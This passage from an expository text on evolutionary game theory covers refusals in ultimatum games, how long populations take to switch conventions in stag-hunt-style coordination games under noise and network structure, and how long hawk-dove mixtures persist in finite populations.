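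The games differ in how many refusers it takes to change the first player's behaviour. In a two-choice version of the best-shot game by Gale and colleagues, the first player earns 0.4 if she contributes. If she contributes nothing, she earns 3.7 when the second player contributes and zero otherwise. Contributing nothing is therefore more profitable unless about 89% of second players refuse to step in. In the two-offer ultimatum game, low offers become unprofitable when only a third of second players refuse them. First players in the best-shot game therefore usually keep contributing nothing, and refusers keep losing money by refusing.

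### Fairness or unfinished learning

The rival explanation is that people refuse low offers because they dislike being treated unfairly. If a responder values turning down an insulting offer more than the money, refusing isn't a mistake, and selection in favour of what people want would preserve it. Some economists include this dislike of unfairness in their models of what players value.

Gale and colleagues object that a flexible enough idea of fairness can justify almost any outcome, and that appealing to fairness doesn't explain where the idea came from. They also cite an experiment on a different bargaining game, in which the experimenters randomly steered groups towards different equilibria. Afterwards, subjects tended to call fair roughly what their own group had ended up claiming. So judgments of fairness can follow from learned behaviour, though the experiment doesn't show that they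 always do. Gale and colleagues concede that their own theory is also hard to refute, because it leaves room to adjust the starting point and the noise.

The minimum offers that responders say they would accept are the best evidence against unfinished learning as a complete explanation. If refusing an offer never brings any benefit, a higher minimum can only reduce the responder's payoff. Akdeniz and van Veelen show that models of this kind, including their own corrected versions, predict that the most common minimum is zero and that higher minimums are steadily rarer. Laboratory experiments don't find this pattern. On the same grounds, Akdeniz and van Veelen reject a model of selfish players who make random errors.

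Their test assumes that the population has reached a balance between selection and mistakes, but after ten rounds it may still be far from one. People who arrive in the laboratory with a habit of insisting on 40% could keep it for a long time, because so little selection acts on it. The learning model would then explain why the habit lasts but not where it came from. Reputation may explain its origin. In a model by Nowak, Page and Sigmund, proposers sometimes find out how little a responder will accept, so someone known to refuse low offers gets better ones. Selection outside the laboratory could therefore favour a taste for refusing them.

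The two explanations are therefore compatible. People may bring a sense of fairness from ordinary life, and playing the game may do little to weaken it. Roth and Erev's results are consistent with this, since a single learning rule reproduced the differences between countries when it started from each country's early choices.

The log-odds calculation suggests that an experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving responders only low offers, round after round, so that the pressure on refusers doesn't fade. With h = 0.1, learning alone would take refusers from 50% to 44% in two or three rounds and to 1% in about 46. If people refuse because they have a stable preference for fairness, refusals should still be common after 46 rounds.

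## Coordination games: the wait for a convention to change

In the ultimatum game, selection against refusers fades as low offers disappear, but in a coordination game, where players do best by doing what others do, selection works against change from the start. Someone who drives on the left where everyone else drives on the right does badly, and so does the first person to hunt stag among hare hunters. Under the replicator equation, a population that has settled on one convention stays there forever. For the convention to change, enough people must first act against their own interest, by accident or as an experiment, so the time to estimate is how long that takes.

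### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

The stag hunt has two conventions. Everyone earns 5 under the stag convention and 3 under the hare convention, and the tipping point between them is 60% stag hunters.

The stag convention is payoff-dominant, which means that everyone earns more under it than under the hare convention. The hare convention is risk-dominant. Norman (2006), in *Rapid Evolution under Inertia*, tests for this by asking what a player should do if she thinks her opponent is equally likely to choose either strategy. Hunting stag would then earn her 2.5 on average and hunting hare 3. In a game with two strategies, the risk-dominant convention also has the larger basin of attraction.

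The two kinds of dominance often coincide. If two people who both use a new technology earn 2 each, two who both use the old one earn 1 each, and a mismatched pair earns nothing, the new technology is dominant in both senses. It pays better once more than a third of the population uses it.

### How rare mistakes select a convention

In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) asked what happens if players never completely stop making mistakes. A simple version of their model has N hunters. In every period, each hunter looks at what the population did in the last period and chooses the strategy with the higher payoff against it, or hare if the payoffs are equal. With a small probability ε, she does the opposite.

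Suppose ten hunters all hunt stag. If three hunt hare by mistake, 70% are still hunting stag, so everyone returns to stag in the next period. If four make the mistake in the same period, only 60% are hunting stag, and everyone hunts hare in the next period. Returning to stag then takes seven simultaneous mistakes. If each hunter's chance of a mistake, ε, is 1%, the chance of at least four mistakes in a period is about 2 × 10^−6, and the chance of at least seven is about 1.2 × 10^−12. Over a very long time, the group will be at the stag convention in only about one period in 1.7 million.

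As mistakes become rarer, the population spends a larger share of its time at the hare convention, because the probability of seven mistakes at once falls faster than the probability of four. In the limit, it spends all its time there. A state is stochastically stable if the fraction of time the population spends in it stays above zero as ε shrinks to zero. Kandori, Mailath and Rob proved that in symmetric games with two strategies and two conventions, the risk-dominant convention is the stochastically stable one. Peyton Young published a similar result the same year for players who respond to a sample of remembered past play.

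The result is attractive because it gives one prediction for a game with two equilibria, whatever the population's history. In the stag hunt, the predicted equilibrium is the worse one, where everyone earns 3 instead of 5.

### The wait for simultaneous mistakes

The argument that identifies the stochastically stable convention also shows how long the population takes to reach it. If a change needs k mistakes in the same period, and each player errs independently with probability ε, the chance of a change in any one period is about

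C(N, k) · ε^k

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k players out of N. The expected wait is one divided by this, so it grows like ε^−k as mistakes become rarer. Halving ε makes the wait 2^k times as long.

With ten stag hunters and ε = 1%, the population switches to hare when four players make mistakes in the same period. There are 210 ways to choose the four, so this happens about once in 500,000 periods. With 100 hunters, the tipping point is at the same proportion, so a switch takes 40 simultaneous mistakes, which have a probability of about 8 × 10^−53 in any one period. The table gives the expected number of periods until a population of stag hunters switches to hare.

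| Hunters | Mistakes needed | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 500,000 | 970 | 78 |
| 20 | 8 | 9 × 10^10 | 350,000 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 40 | 1.3 × 10^52 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^14 |

The wait grows exponentially with the size of the population. At ε = 1%, each additional hunter multiplies it by about 3.2 in large populations. A small group that makes many mistakes can change its convention within a lifetime, but in this model a large group will, in practice, never change. Even the group of ten has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching within fifty periods, which is how long Roth's most durable labour markets lasted.

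So assuming that mistakes are very rare makes the prediction precise but also irrelevant to any real population of more than a few people. Most later work on the problem looks for realistic changes to the model that shorten the wait.

### Breaking the change into small steps

The calculation assumes that people reverse a mistake in the next period unless enough others make the same one at the same time. If the population can stay at a point between the old convention and the new one, the mistakes no longer have to happen together.

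Norman summarises a general method for such cases that Glenn Ellison worked out in 2000. It compares a convention's radius with its coradius. The radius is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of the convention's basin of attraction. The coradius is the number of mistakes needed to reach the convention from the worst possible starting point. For ten hunters, the hare convention has a radius of 7 and a coradius of 4. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the convention is stochastically stable, and the wait to reach it is at most of order ε to the power of minus the coradius.

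To calculate the modified coradius, one adds up the mistakes along a path and subtracts the radius of each intermediate resting point. The theorem still holds with this smaller number in place of the coradius.

Ellison's example was a mouse evolving into a bat. Suppose a wing takes ten mutations, each with a 1% chance of appearing in a given period. If a mouse with part of a wing can't survive, all ten have to appear together, which takes about 10^20 periods. If every intermediate animal survives as well as a mouse, the path has nine resting points, each with a radius of 1, so the modified coradius is 10 − 9 = 1. The wait is then about 5,500 periods, even if each mutation is as likely to be lost as gained.

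Norman applies this to people who face switching costs. Although these costs discourage change, they can speed up a change of convention because they also stop people from correcting mistakes. Suppose that hunters switch only if they would gain more than 1. In the stag hunt, nobody switches while the share of stag hunters is between 40% and 80%. Starting from 100 stag hunters, 20 simultaneous mistakes bring the population into this range. After that, single mistakes can accumulate at any pace until the share drops below 40% and the remaining stag hunters stop hunting stag. The modified coradius is 20, compared with a coradius of 40 without the costs.

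Norman proves that switching costs above a small threshold shorten the wait in this way for a class of games that includes pure coordination games with any number of strategies. The effect survives if people who face such costs also experiment less, as long as they don't experiment much less. The reduction is enormous in relative terms, but the first step still requires 20 simultaneous mistakes, which take about 4 × 10^19 periods at ε = 1%, so change is not fast unless the first step is small too.

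### When learning itself is noisy

In Binmore and Samuelson's model, people give up a strategy after a disappointing result and copy someone else, and luck affects both steps. After a poor result, a stag hunter may copy one of the few hare hunters, even though stag hunters do better on average. Only the first hare hunter has to appear by mutation. After that, a run of bad luck can lead stag hunters to switch one at a time until the population passes the tipping point.

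The number of simultaneous mutations needed therefore falls from k to one, so the wait grows like 1/ε instead of ε^−k when mutations are very rare. This is why the two waits quoted earlier for 100 players differ so much, at about 3 × 10^5 and about 1.7 × 10^72 periods. In that example the mutation rate is one in a thousand, and the change needs 33 simultaneous mutations in the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob.

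Noisy learning doesn't remove the exponential growth with population size, because the run of bad luck has to last longer in a larger population. So, Ohtsuki and Kato (2014), in *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games*, study a similar rule, in which players compare themselves with random others and usually, but not always, imitate those who earn more. They call each convention a metastable state, meaning one that looks settled for a long time but that the population eventually leaves by chance. In a fully mixed population, its lifetime is roughly proportional to e^(N·S), where S depends on the payoffs between the convention and the tipping point. (Stable mixtures of strategies can last exponentially long for similar reasons.)

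In the weak version of the stag hunt, where the payoff differences are a few hundredths, S for the stag convention is about 0.008 if mutations are rare enough. The exponential factor is then about 2 for 100 hunters, 3,000 for 1,000 hunters, and 5 × 10^34 for 10,000 hunters. Making selection ten times stronger raises this factor as much as making the population ten times larger, so although stronger selection takes a population to a convention sooner, it also keeps it there far longer.

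How noise enters the model can also determine which convention the population favours. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, simultaneous mistakes carry the population past the tipping point, so only the distance to that point matters. In Binmore and Samuelson's model, the population has to move there against selection, so the strength of selection along the way matters too. They give an example in which neither convention is risk-dominant, but people under the payoff-dominant one are almost never disappointed and so almost never switch. The long-run odds in its favour are (4/3)^N, or about 3 × 10^12 to one for 100 players. The population still favours the payoff-dominant convention when they change the payoffs slightly to make the other one risk-dominant.

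### Interaction with neighbours

In the models so far, each player responds to the whole population. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, compared this with players who interact only with a few neighbours. He concluded that history largely determines play in a large mixed population, but that under local interaction it is more reasonable to expect the risk-dominant convention to win soon enough to matter.

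To see why, suppose the stag hunters stand on a circle and each responds only to the people on either side. If one neighbour hunts hare and the other hunts stag, hare yields 3 and stag yields 2.5 on average, so one neighbour who hunts hare is enough to make hare the better choice. Two adjacent hare hunters therefore never go back to stag. The people just outside the pair also have one neighbour who hunts hare, so they switch when they next reconsider, and the cluster grows at both ends.

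A rough calculation gives the speed. Suppose that people reconsider one at a time, once per generation on average, and err with probability ε when they do. A single mistaken hare hunter goes back to stag if she reconsiders before either neighbour does, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise she becomes part of a pair. New clusters therefore start at a rate of 2ε/3 per person per generation, and each end of a cluster advances by about one person per generation. A given person is still hunting stag after t generations only if no cluster has started near enough and early enough to reach her. The expected number of clusters that could have reached her is (2/3)ε·t², so the share of stag hunters left is about

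e^(−(2/3)·ε·t²)

With ε = 1%, half the circle has switched after about 10 generations and 90% after about 19. Population size doesn't appear in the formula, because a circle ten times as long has ten times as many clusters growing at once. Binmore and Samuelson report Ellison's comparison of the circle with the mixed population for 100 players when mistakes are very rare. Halving the mistake rate roughly doubles the wait on the circle, but it multiplies the wait in the mixed population by 2^33, or more than 8 billion, because 33 mistakes have to coincide there.

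So and colleagues show how large a cluster has to be when people live in groups. They arrange patches in a ring, with many people in each patch, and let people in neighbouring patches swap places. A small cluster of patches with the risk-dominant convention dissolves, because migrants from outside swamp it. Above a critical length, it expands. In units that take migration into account, this length is roughly

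L_c = 2π · √[(1/w) · (1/A + 1/B)]

where w is the intensity of selection, and A and B are what a player loses by deviating alone from each of the two conventions. Weaker selection and smaller payoff differences both make the critical cluster longer. So does migration, since the number of patches in the cluster grows with the square root of the migration rate.

In the simulations with 40 people per patch, the critical length is about 71 patches. A ring of 35 patches changes convention all at once, as a mixed population does, while in a ring of 140 the change begins in one small region and spreads. Beyond the critical length, adding patches no longer makes the risk-dominated convention last exponentially longer, although it still makes the risk-dominant one last longer.

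But the wait still grows exponentially with the number of people in each patch, because a whole cluster of patches has to cross the tipping point by chance. Local structure removes the effect of total population size only if the groups that have to change first are small.

### Which networks are slow

Real networks are neither circles nor fully mixed groups. *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (Montanari and Saberi, 2008) shows how to calculate the wait for any network when mistakes are very rare. Players in its model follow the logit rule, which makes them less likely to make a choice the more payoff they would lose by it.

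As people switch to the risk-dominant convention one after another, each link between someone who has switched and someone who hasn't is a mismatch that holds the change back. The total at each stage is the number of these links minus a bonus for each person who has switched, and the bonus is larger when risk dominance is stronger. The barrier is the highest total reached along the way, and the population tends to follow the order of switching that keeps it lowest. The wait grows exponentially with the barrier of the network's slowest part.

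When a switch spreads outwards from one point on a circle of 100 people, only two links are ever mismatched. In a fully mixed group of 100, 2,500 links are mismatched at the halfway stage. A grid on which each person has four neighbours lies between these two cases. A square block of hare hunters with side L has 4L links to the outside, and in the stag hunt each hare hunter brings a bonus of 0.8, so the barrier is 4L − 0.8L². This increases until L = 2.5 and then decreases. Once chance has produced a block of about three by three, it tends to grow until it covers the grid, however large the grid is. If one person next to a flat side of the block hunts hare by mistake, her neighbours along that side then have a second neighbour who hunts hare. That is enough to make them switch, so a new row fills in.

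Montanari and Saberi prove that the barrier stays bounded on every network that fits into a space of fixed dimension with links of limited length. On random networks where everyone has the same number of links, unless the payoff advantage is large, the barrier grows in proportion to the population, so the wait grows exponentially with population size. A grid with some long-distance links behaves like a random network if those links become rarer slowly with distance. If they become rarer quickly, the new convention spreads across most of the network and then gets stuck at small, tightly connected groups.

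Long-distance links slow down a change of convention because a person in a well-connected network has many contacts who still follow the old one. The same links speed up an epidemic, since one contact can be enough to infect someone. The speed of a change of convention depends on how the links are arranged, so it can differ between two networks even if everyone in both has the same number of neighbours.

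Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, point out a limit of this analysis. It assumes that noise goes to zero, and as it does, even one person takes extremely long to switch before any of her neighbours does. The method can therefore show which networks become slower as they grow, but not that any of them is fast in absolute terms.

### Moderate noise in a fully mixed population

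Kreindler and Young themselves hold the noise at a fixed, moderate level and show that change can then be fast without any local structure. Two people who both use the old convention earn 1 each, two who both use the new one earn 1 + α, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. Players again follow the logit rule. When a share x of the population has adopted the new convention, someone who reconsiders chooses it with probability

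f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(β·(1 − (2 + α)·x)))

A larger β means less noise. When nobody has adopted yet, the probability of adopting is 1/(1 + e^β), the initial error rate. In a large population, the share of adopters, x, changes at the rate f(x) − x per generation.

With little noise, f(x) falls below x at some low level of adoption, and the new convention stalls there. The population then has to wait for a chance fluctuation to carry it further, which takes exponentially long in N. With more noise or a larger payoff gain, f(x) stays above x until most people have adopted, so the share keeps rising and the wait is bounded however large the population is. Solving for the point at which the obstacle disappears gives these thresholds:

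| Initial error rate | Payoff gain needed for fast change |
|---|---|
| 1% | 615% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 12% or more | any gain |

Suppose the initial error rate is 5%. If the new convention is 50% better than the old one, adoption stalls just below 10%. If it is 100% better, half the population adopts it within about 13 generations and 99% within about 17. Adoption takes about nine of those generations to rise from 5% to 20%, so an observer could easily mistake a successful change for a stalled one. For an error rate of about 5%, Kreindler and Young put typical waits at 20 to 50 generations, similar to the waits in Ellison's local models.

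The noise doesn't have to consist of mistakes, so an error rate of 5% or 10% is more plausible than it may seem. Kreindler and Young show that a large population behaves the same way if no one makes mistakes but people differ in how much they like each option. A few people then adopt the new convention early because it suits them, and each adoption makes it a little more attractive to the next person.

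The result depends on this gradual response. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, a player ignores the new convention until enough others use it to make it the better choice, and then adopts it at once. If the new convention is 100% better, the threshold is one third of the population. A constant error rate of 5% would leave a large population stuck far below that threshold, but the same initial error rate is enough to get past it under the logit rule. The logit rule seems more realistic, since people are more likely to make mistakes that lower their payoff only slightly, and researchers have used it to model the choices of laboratory subjects.

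Limited information can have a similar effect. Kreindler and Young discuss work by William Sandholm on players who respond to a small random sample of others. Suppose that each hunter looks at two random people and then does what is best against them. As on the circle, one hare hunter out of two is enough to make hare the better choice. If a share y of the population hunts hare, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − (1 − y)², so

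dy/dt = 1 − (1 − y)² − y = y(1 − y)

This is the replicator equation for a strategy with a constant advantage of s = 1. The tipping point has disappeared, and hare hunters go from 1% to 99% in 9.2 generations by the log-odds formula. The payoffs are the same as in the original stag hunt, and the only difference is that people see two others instead of everyone.

### When everyone responds at once

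All these models have two strategies, and *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games* (Arieli and Young, 2016) shows that their fast results are not guaranteed to carry over to larger games. The paper studies games with several roles, each filled by a separate population of N people. In these games, players can get from any combination of strategies to a Nash equilibrium through a series of switches, each of which benefits the player who makes it. Coordination games belong to this class.

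One constructed game has three roles and only eight strategies in total, and its equilibria are trivial to compute. If people reconsider their strategies independently, the time it takes to come near an equilibrium can still grow exponentially with the population size N. The path to the equilibrium requires people in one role to change strategies while those in another keep theirs. In a large population, some people in every role are always changing strategies, so on average the population can keep missing the path and return to it only by a rare coincidence.

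Arieli and Young find that noise affecting many people together solves this problem. A breakdown in communications might keep everyone in one group from learning about an alternative for a while, or a switching cost might deter all the users of a product from changing. Such shocks make people respond less often, but they also keep one group's choices fixed while another group's change, so the population can follow the path one switch at a time. Arieli and Young prove that the time stays bounded as the population grows for a general class of such shocks.

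Their bound can still be large, because it grows exponentially with the number of strategies, and also as changes in one population affect payoffs in the others less. Their measure of convergence is strict, since it requires the population to stay close to equilibrium for most of a long period, not just pass near it.

### What decides between slow and fast

Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, give a general condition that covers most of the fast cases. Under their definition, a population converges fast to a set of states if, as N grows, the time it takes to reach the set stays bounded and its chance of leaving the set within any fixed period goes to zero. To prove the first part, one looks for a measure of progress that rises on average by at least a fixed amount c per generation from every state outside the set. If the measure has to rise by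 V in total, the population arrives after at most about V/c generations.

Under the logit rule with enough noise, the share of adopters is such a measure. On Ellison's circle it isn't, because once hare hunters fill more than half the circle in a single block, mistakes inside the block can remove them faster than its edges add new ones. Ellison and colleagues therefore also count the people for whom hare is the better choice. A weighted sum of the two quantities rises on average until hare is the better choice for most people.

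They also apply the condition to a mixture of local and global interaction that earlier methods couldn't handle. Each person on a circle responds to her two neighbours and to two people drawn at random from the whole population, and adopts the risk-dominant strategy if at least two of the four use it. Without mistakes, small clusters shrink from the edges and disappear. If the mistake rate ε is above 6.5%, the population quickly reaches a state where more than a share 1 − 1.5ε of people use the risk-dominant strategy. This lower bound is about 90% when ε is just above the threshold and 85% when ε is 10%.

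The condition concerns how many people have to change before the change tends to continue by itself. If that number is fixed, chance will produce such a group somewhere within a time that doesn't grow with the population. If it is a fixed proportion of the population, the wait grows exponentially with population size. The table compares the cases in which stag hunters change to hare.

| How people respond | Group needed among 100 | Group needed among 1,000 |
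|---|---|---|
| To everyone | 40 at once | 400 at once |
| To everyone, with a switching cost of 1 | 20 at once, then one at a time | 200 at once, then one at a time |
| To four neighbours on a grid | about 9 | about 9 |
| To two neighbours on a circle | 2 | 2 |
| To two random people | 1, which dies out half the time | 1, which dies out half the time |

Noise determines how often a group of the required size appears, and under a gradual response rule, enough noise removes the need for such a group. A larger payoff advantage makes the required group smaller because the tipping point is closer to the old convention. The network determines whether people in a small group see mostly each other or mostly outsiders. Intermediate resting points let the group form gradually, which greatly shortens the wait if it would otherwise have to form all at once.

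In most of these models, only the change towards the risk-dominant convention becomes fast. On the circle, a hunter goes back to hare as soon as one of her two neighbours does, so a cluster of stag hunters shrinks from both ends. The features that let hare hunting spread in ten or twenty generations therefore make stag hunting, the better-paying convention, harder to establish. Players in these models respond to what others are doing now, so people who look ahead may behave differently, especially if the payoffs are about to change.

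The mistake rate and the pattern of contacts matter more for a forecast than which convention is stochastically stable. A large, well-mixed population that rarely makes mistakes will most likely keep its current convention for as long as the payoffs stay the same. If people mostly follow a few neighbours, or often try things for their own reasons, the risk-dominant convention can take over within a few dozen generations, soon enough to happen within the fifty rounds that the most stable labour markets lasted.

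## The hawk-dove game: mixtures that last because the population is large

In a coordination game the common strategy does better, so selection removes rare ones. In the hawk-dove game the rare strategy does better, so selection protects whichever strategy is closer to dying out. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. Two hawks each win half the time on average, but a fight costs C, which they split. With V = 1 and C = 2, the payoffs to the animal in the row are:

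| | Other is a hawk | Other is a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dove | 0 | 0.5 |

If a share x of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 1/2 − x more than a dove on average. Hawks therefore spread when they make up less than half and decline when they make up more. Under the replicator equation, any population that starts with both types converges to an even mixture and stays there. For other values of V and C with C above V, the equilibrium share of hawks is V/C.

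A finite population can't stay at this mixture forever. Without mutation, a type that has died out never returns, and in every generation there is some chance, perhaps tiny, that bad luck eliminates the hawks or the doves. Given unlimited time, this is certain to happen. One theory's prediction of a permanent mixture is therefore right over shorter timescales, while the other's prediction that a single strategy takes over is right over much longer ones.

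### How long the mixture lasts

Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, calculate the lifetime of such mixtures for several copying rules. The simplest is one in which a randomly chosen animal compares herself with another and copies her with a probability that rises with the other's payoff advantage. A dove meets a hawk as often as a hawk meets a dove, so only the copying probabilities determine which way the number of hawks tends to move. Under this rule,

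(chance of one more hawk) / (chance of one fewer) = exp(β × payoff difference)

where β measures how strongly payoffs affect copying. N comparisons make one generation. Write the payoff difference as a(1/2 − x), where a is 1 for the payoffs in the table.

Suppose that the population has been near the mixture for a long time, and let P(n) be the probability that it contains n hawks. Moves from n to n + 1 are then about as frequent as moves back, so P(n + 1) is larger than P(n) by a factor of about exp(βa(1/2 − n/N)). Between a single hawk and the even mixture there are about N/2 such factors. Their exponents fall steadily from βa/2 to zero, so they average βa/4, and multiplying the factors gives

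P(N/2) / P(1) ≈ exp(N/2 × βa/4) = exp(Nβa/8)

Hawks can die out only when a single one is left. The probability that the population is in that state is proportional to exp(−Nβa/8), and the same is true for a single dove. The lifetime of the mixture therefore grows like exp(Nβa/8), apart from a prefactor that changes much more slowly with N. The table gives exp(Nβa/8) for βa = 1 and the average lifetime calculated exactly from the step probabilities.

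| Animals | exp(N/8) | Generations until one type is lost | The same without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 520 | 1,800 | 68 |
| 100 | 270,000 | 580,000 | 138 |

Selection hardly prolongs the mixture among ten animals, but among a hundred it makes the mixture last more than four thousand times as long. Moving to the mixture is quick by comparison, since hawks in a large population with the same payoffs go from 10% to 45% in about 21 generations. If the payoffs stay fixed for fifty generations, as in the most durable of Roth's labour markets, a mixture of 100 animals has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of ending in that time.

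As with conventions, stronger selection makes the population reach the mixture sooner and keep it longer. Doubling β roughly halves the time to reach the mixture but squares the exponential factor in the time until one type is lost. For 100 animals, that factor rises from 270,000 to about 7 × 10^10. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) shows that when selection is very weak, strengthening it also lengthens the wait for one type to be lost in large hawk-dove populations, but shortens it in coordination games.

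### The population before anything dies out

The final state may be hundreds of thousands of generations away, so it helps to describe the population given that both types are still present. Denisov, Vershinina and colleagues (2020), in *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems*, trace this idea to the mathematician Akiva Yaglom. In 1947 he considered processes that eventually enter a state they can never leave, and asked how such a process is distributed after a long time if it hasn't entered that state yet. This is called the quasi-stationary distribution.

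For the copying rule above, with βa = 1, the distribution is close to a bell curve around N/2 with a standard deviation of √N animals. With 100 animals the standard deviation is 10, so extinction is five standard deviations from the mixture. With ten animals it is only 1.6 standard deviations away, so ordinary fluctuations can reach it. Other copying rules change the shape of the tails, where extinction always starts. Assaf and Mobilia show that in the Moran process, a bell curve fits the middle of the distribution well but not the ends.

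Once the population has settled into this distribution, its chance of losing a type is the same in every generation. After t generations, the probability that the mixture still exists is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average lifetime. A mixture that has lasted 100,000 generations therefore has the same expected remaining lifetime as one that has lasted 1,000, and an observer could not tell from its history that it was about to end.

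Zhou and Qian (2011), in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, turn the distribution into a picture. They define a function ψ(x), the transient landscape, so that the probability of finding the population at x is roughly proportional to exp(−Nψ(x)). The function itself doesn't depend on N. In our example it is

ψ(x) = −βa·x(1 − x)/2

which is a valley with its lowest point at x = 1/2 and a depth of βa/8. The replicator equation always moves a population downhill, and only chance moves it uphill. The logarithm of the lifetime is roughly N times the depth of the valley.

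The landscape also shows how losing a mixture differs from changing a convention. The stag hunt has a hill in the middle and a valley at each end, so a population that gets past the hill rolls down to the other convention. In the hawk-dove game, the valley is in the middle and both ends are at the top of a slope. Selection opposes the loss of a type until its last member is gone, and the population then stays there only because nobody is left to reintroduce the lost type. If we add a small chance that a lost type reappears, the population slides back into the valley.

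The two theories disagree because they take two limits in a different order. Taking N to infinity first, with the time span fixed, removes chance and makes the mixture permanent, while taking time to infinity first, with N fixed, means one type always dies out. A real population has a finite size and a finite time ahead of it, so its mixture should last if that time is short compared with exp(Nβa/8). Because this quantity grows exponentially with N, a population doesn't have to be very large to be treated as infinite. With βa = 1, about 105 animals are enough for the mixture to last a million generations on average.

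The long transient in the hawk-dove game is the equilibrium that the simpler theory predicts, whereas the slow transient in the ultimatum game kept the population away from the outcome that the usual theory predicts. A forecaster who predicted the true final state of the hawk-dove game would be wrong for nearly all of the population's history.

The transient doesn't always agree with the simpler theory in this way. Denisov and colleagues study a game between two populations in which one gains from matching the other's choice and the other gains from avoiding a match. The quasi-stationary distribution is centred on the equilibrium, where half of each population makes each choice. But with 200 players in each population, the distribution dips there, because the populations circle the equilibrium and spend less time at it than around it. The average alone would therefore give a misleading idea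 of what they do.

### Why a common approximation misjudges rare escapes

Exact calculations become awkward with more than two strategies, so researchers often use a diffusion approximation. It replaces changes of one individual at a time with continuous movement that has an average speed and normally distributed noise. Zhou and Qian show that this works for the population's movement towards the mixture and its fluctuations nearby, but not for the time until the population makes a rare escape from the mixture.

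An escape takes many steps against selection, and its probability is the product of one factor per step. The diffusion approximation gets each factor slightly wrong, and the errors multiply. Zhou and Qian illustrate this with a simple random walk. Suppose a step towards the exit is always half as likely as a step away from it. Their formulas then show that the true average wait is about 19 times as long as the diffusion approximation predicts if the exit is 100 steps away, and about 4 × 10^11 times as long if it is 1,000 steps away. The true and approximate waits agree when selection pushes the walk towards the exit.

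In our hawk-dove example, the error is smaller because the steps near the mixture are almost unbiased. The approximation makes the lifetime about 12% too short for 100 animals and too short by a factor of 3.6 for 1,000. The exponential factor for 1,000 animals is about 2 × 10^54, so the forecast doesn't change. In coordination games, the error can change a conclusion because the long-run outcome depends on which of two rare escapes is rarer. Zhou and Qian give payoffs for which the original process favours neither convention but its diffusion approximation favours one of them.

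They also examine a different diffusion, due to Hänggi and colleagues, that reproduces the long-run distribution correctly but gets the size of short-term fluctuations wrong away from the resting point. Assaf and Mobilia avoid the problem by approximating the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself. For the 100 animals in the table, their formula gives about 530,000 generations, compared with the exact 580,000.

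### A likely takeover that takes almost forever

Antal and Scheuring found that the time a dominant strategy needs to take over grows as ln N, where N is the population size. They found the same rule in coordination games, where a takeover is extremely unlikely in a large population but quick when it happens. In games like hawk-dove, the time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with N.

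The chance of a takeover can still be high. In one example, A earns 1 against itself and 4 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 1 against itself. The replicator equation leads to 60% A. In a large finite population whose members reproduce in proportion to these payoffs, Antal and Scheuring's formula gives a single A player a 75% chance of eventually taking over. But the takeover time grows like 1.22^N, a factor of about 6 × 10^8 for 100 players, and the population spends nearly all of that time in the mixture. Someone who predicted from the 75% figure alone would expect to find all-A populations but would almost never see one.

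When Antal and Scheuring raise A's payoff against itself towards 3, the mixture moves towards 100% A, and takeover time grows exponentially only at larger population sizes. In smaller populations, a takeover can be faster than it would be without selection.

### What shortens the stay

The position of the mixture also affects its lifetime in the hawk-dove game. If hawks make up a share x* of the mixture, the exponent for losing the hawks is Nβa·x*²/2, and the exponent for losing the doves is Nβa·(1 − x*)²/2. The smaller exponent determines the lifetime. Lowering the value of the resource from 1 to 0.4 moves the mixture from 50% to 20% hawks, and the exponential factor for 100 animals falls from 270,000 to about 7. Both mixtures are stable under the replicator equation, but only the even one is likely to last more than a few hundred generations.

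When selection is fast compared with interaction, it can change which convention is favoured in the stag hunt, and it can also make a mixture disappear. In *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez let s random pairs play between one birth and the next, then reset everyone's payoff to zero. Their example is the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and each would rather let the other clear it. If both shovel, they earn 1 each. If only one shovels, that driver earns 0.2 and the other earns 1.8. If neither shovels, they earn 0.01 each. As in hawk-dove, a strategy does better when it is rare, and the mixture is 19% shovellers.

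With 100 players and s = 100, the population stays near 19% shovellers for a long time wherever it starts. At s = 10 the mixture has a lower share of shovellers, and at s = 5 there is no lasting mixture, so the population drifts towards having no shovellers at all. The extreme case, s = 1, shows why, because only the two who have just played can reproduce. If both use the same strategy, that strategy reproduces whatever they earned. If they use different strategies, the one who didn't shovel reproduces with probability 1.8/2, or 90%. This holds however rare shovellers are, so they lose the advantage of rarity. In a large population, the replicator equation then has a constant selection strength of 0.8 in favour of those who don't shovel, and they go from 1% to 99% in about 11.5 generations.

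Roca and colleagues tested whether the result could just reflect a small effective population, since only a few players count when s is small. They gave every player some fitness that doesn't depend on the game. The effect of fast selection weakened but was still visible when this background fitness was about as large as the payoffs from the game.

How long a mixture lasts also depends on who interacts with whom. On a circle where players interact only with their two neighbours, the descendants of a single newcomer form one block. Only players at the block's two edges meet the other type, and their payoffs don't depend on how rare their type is in the population. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017) finds that, for broad ranges of payoffs in games like hawk-dove, the average time until one type is lost on such a circle grows polynomially with N, for example as N³, rather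 than exponentially.

Other networks can keep a mixture going for a very long time. In *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023) simulated the snowdrift game and two others on grids and on networks where a few players have very many links. In several combinations of game and network, the time until one strategy took over jumped when the cost or benefit of cooperating passed certain values. For the snowdrift game on a grid, this happened with just 25 players.

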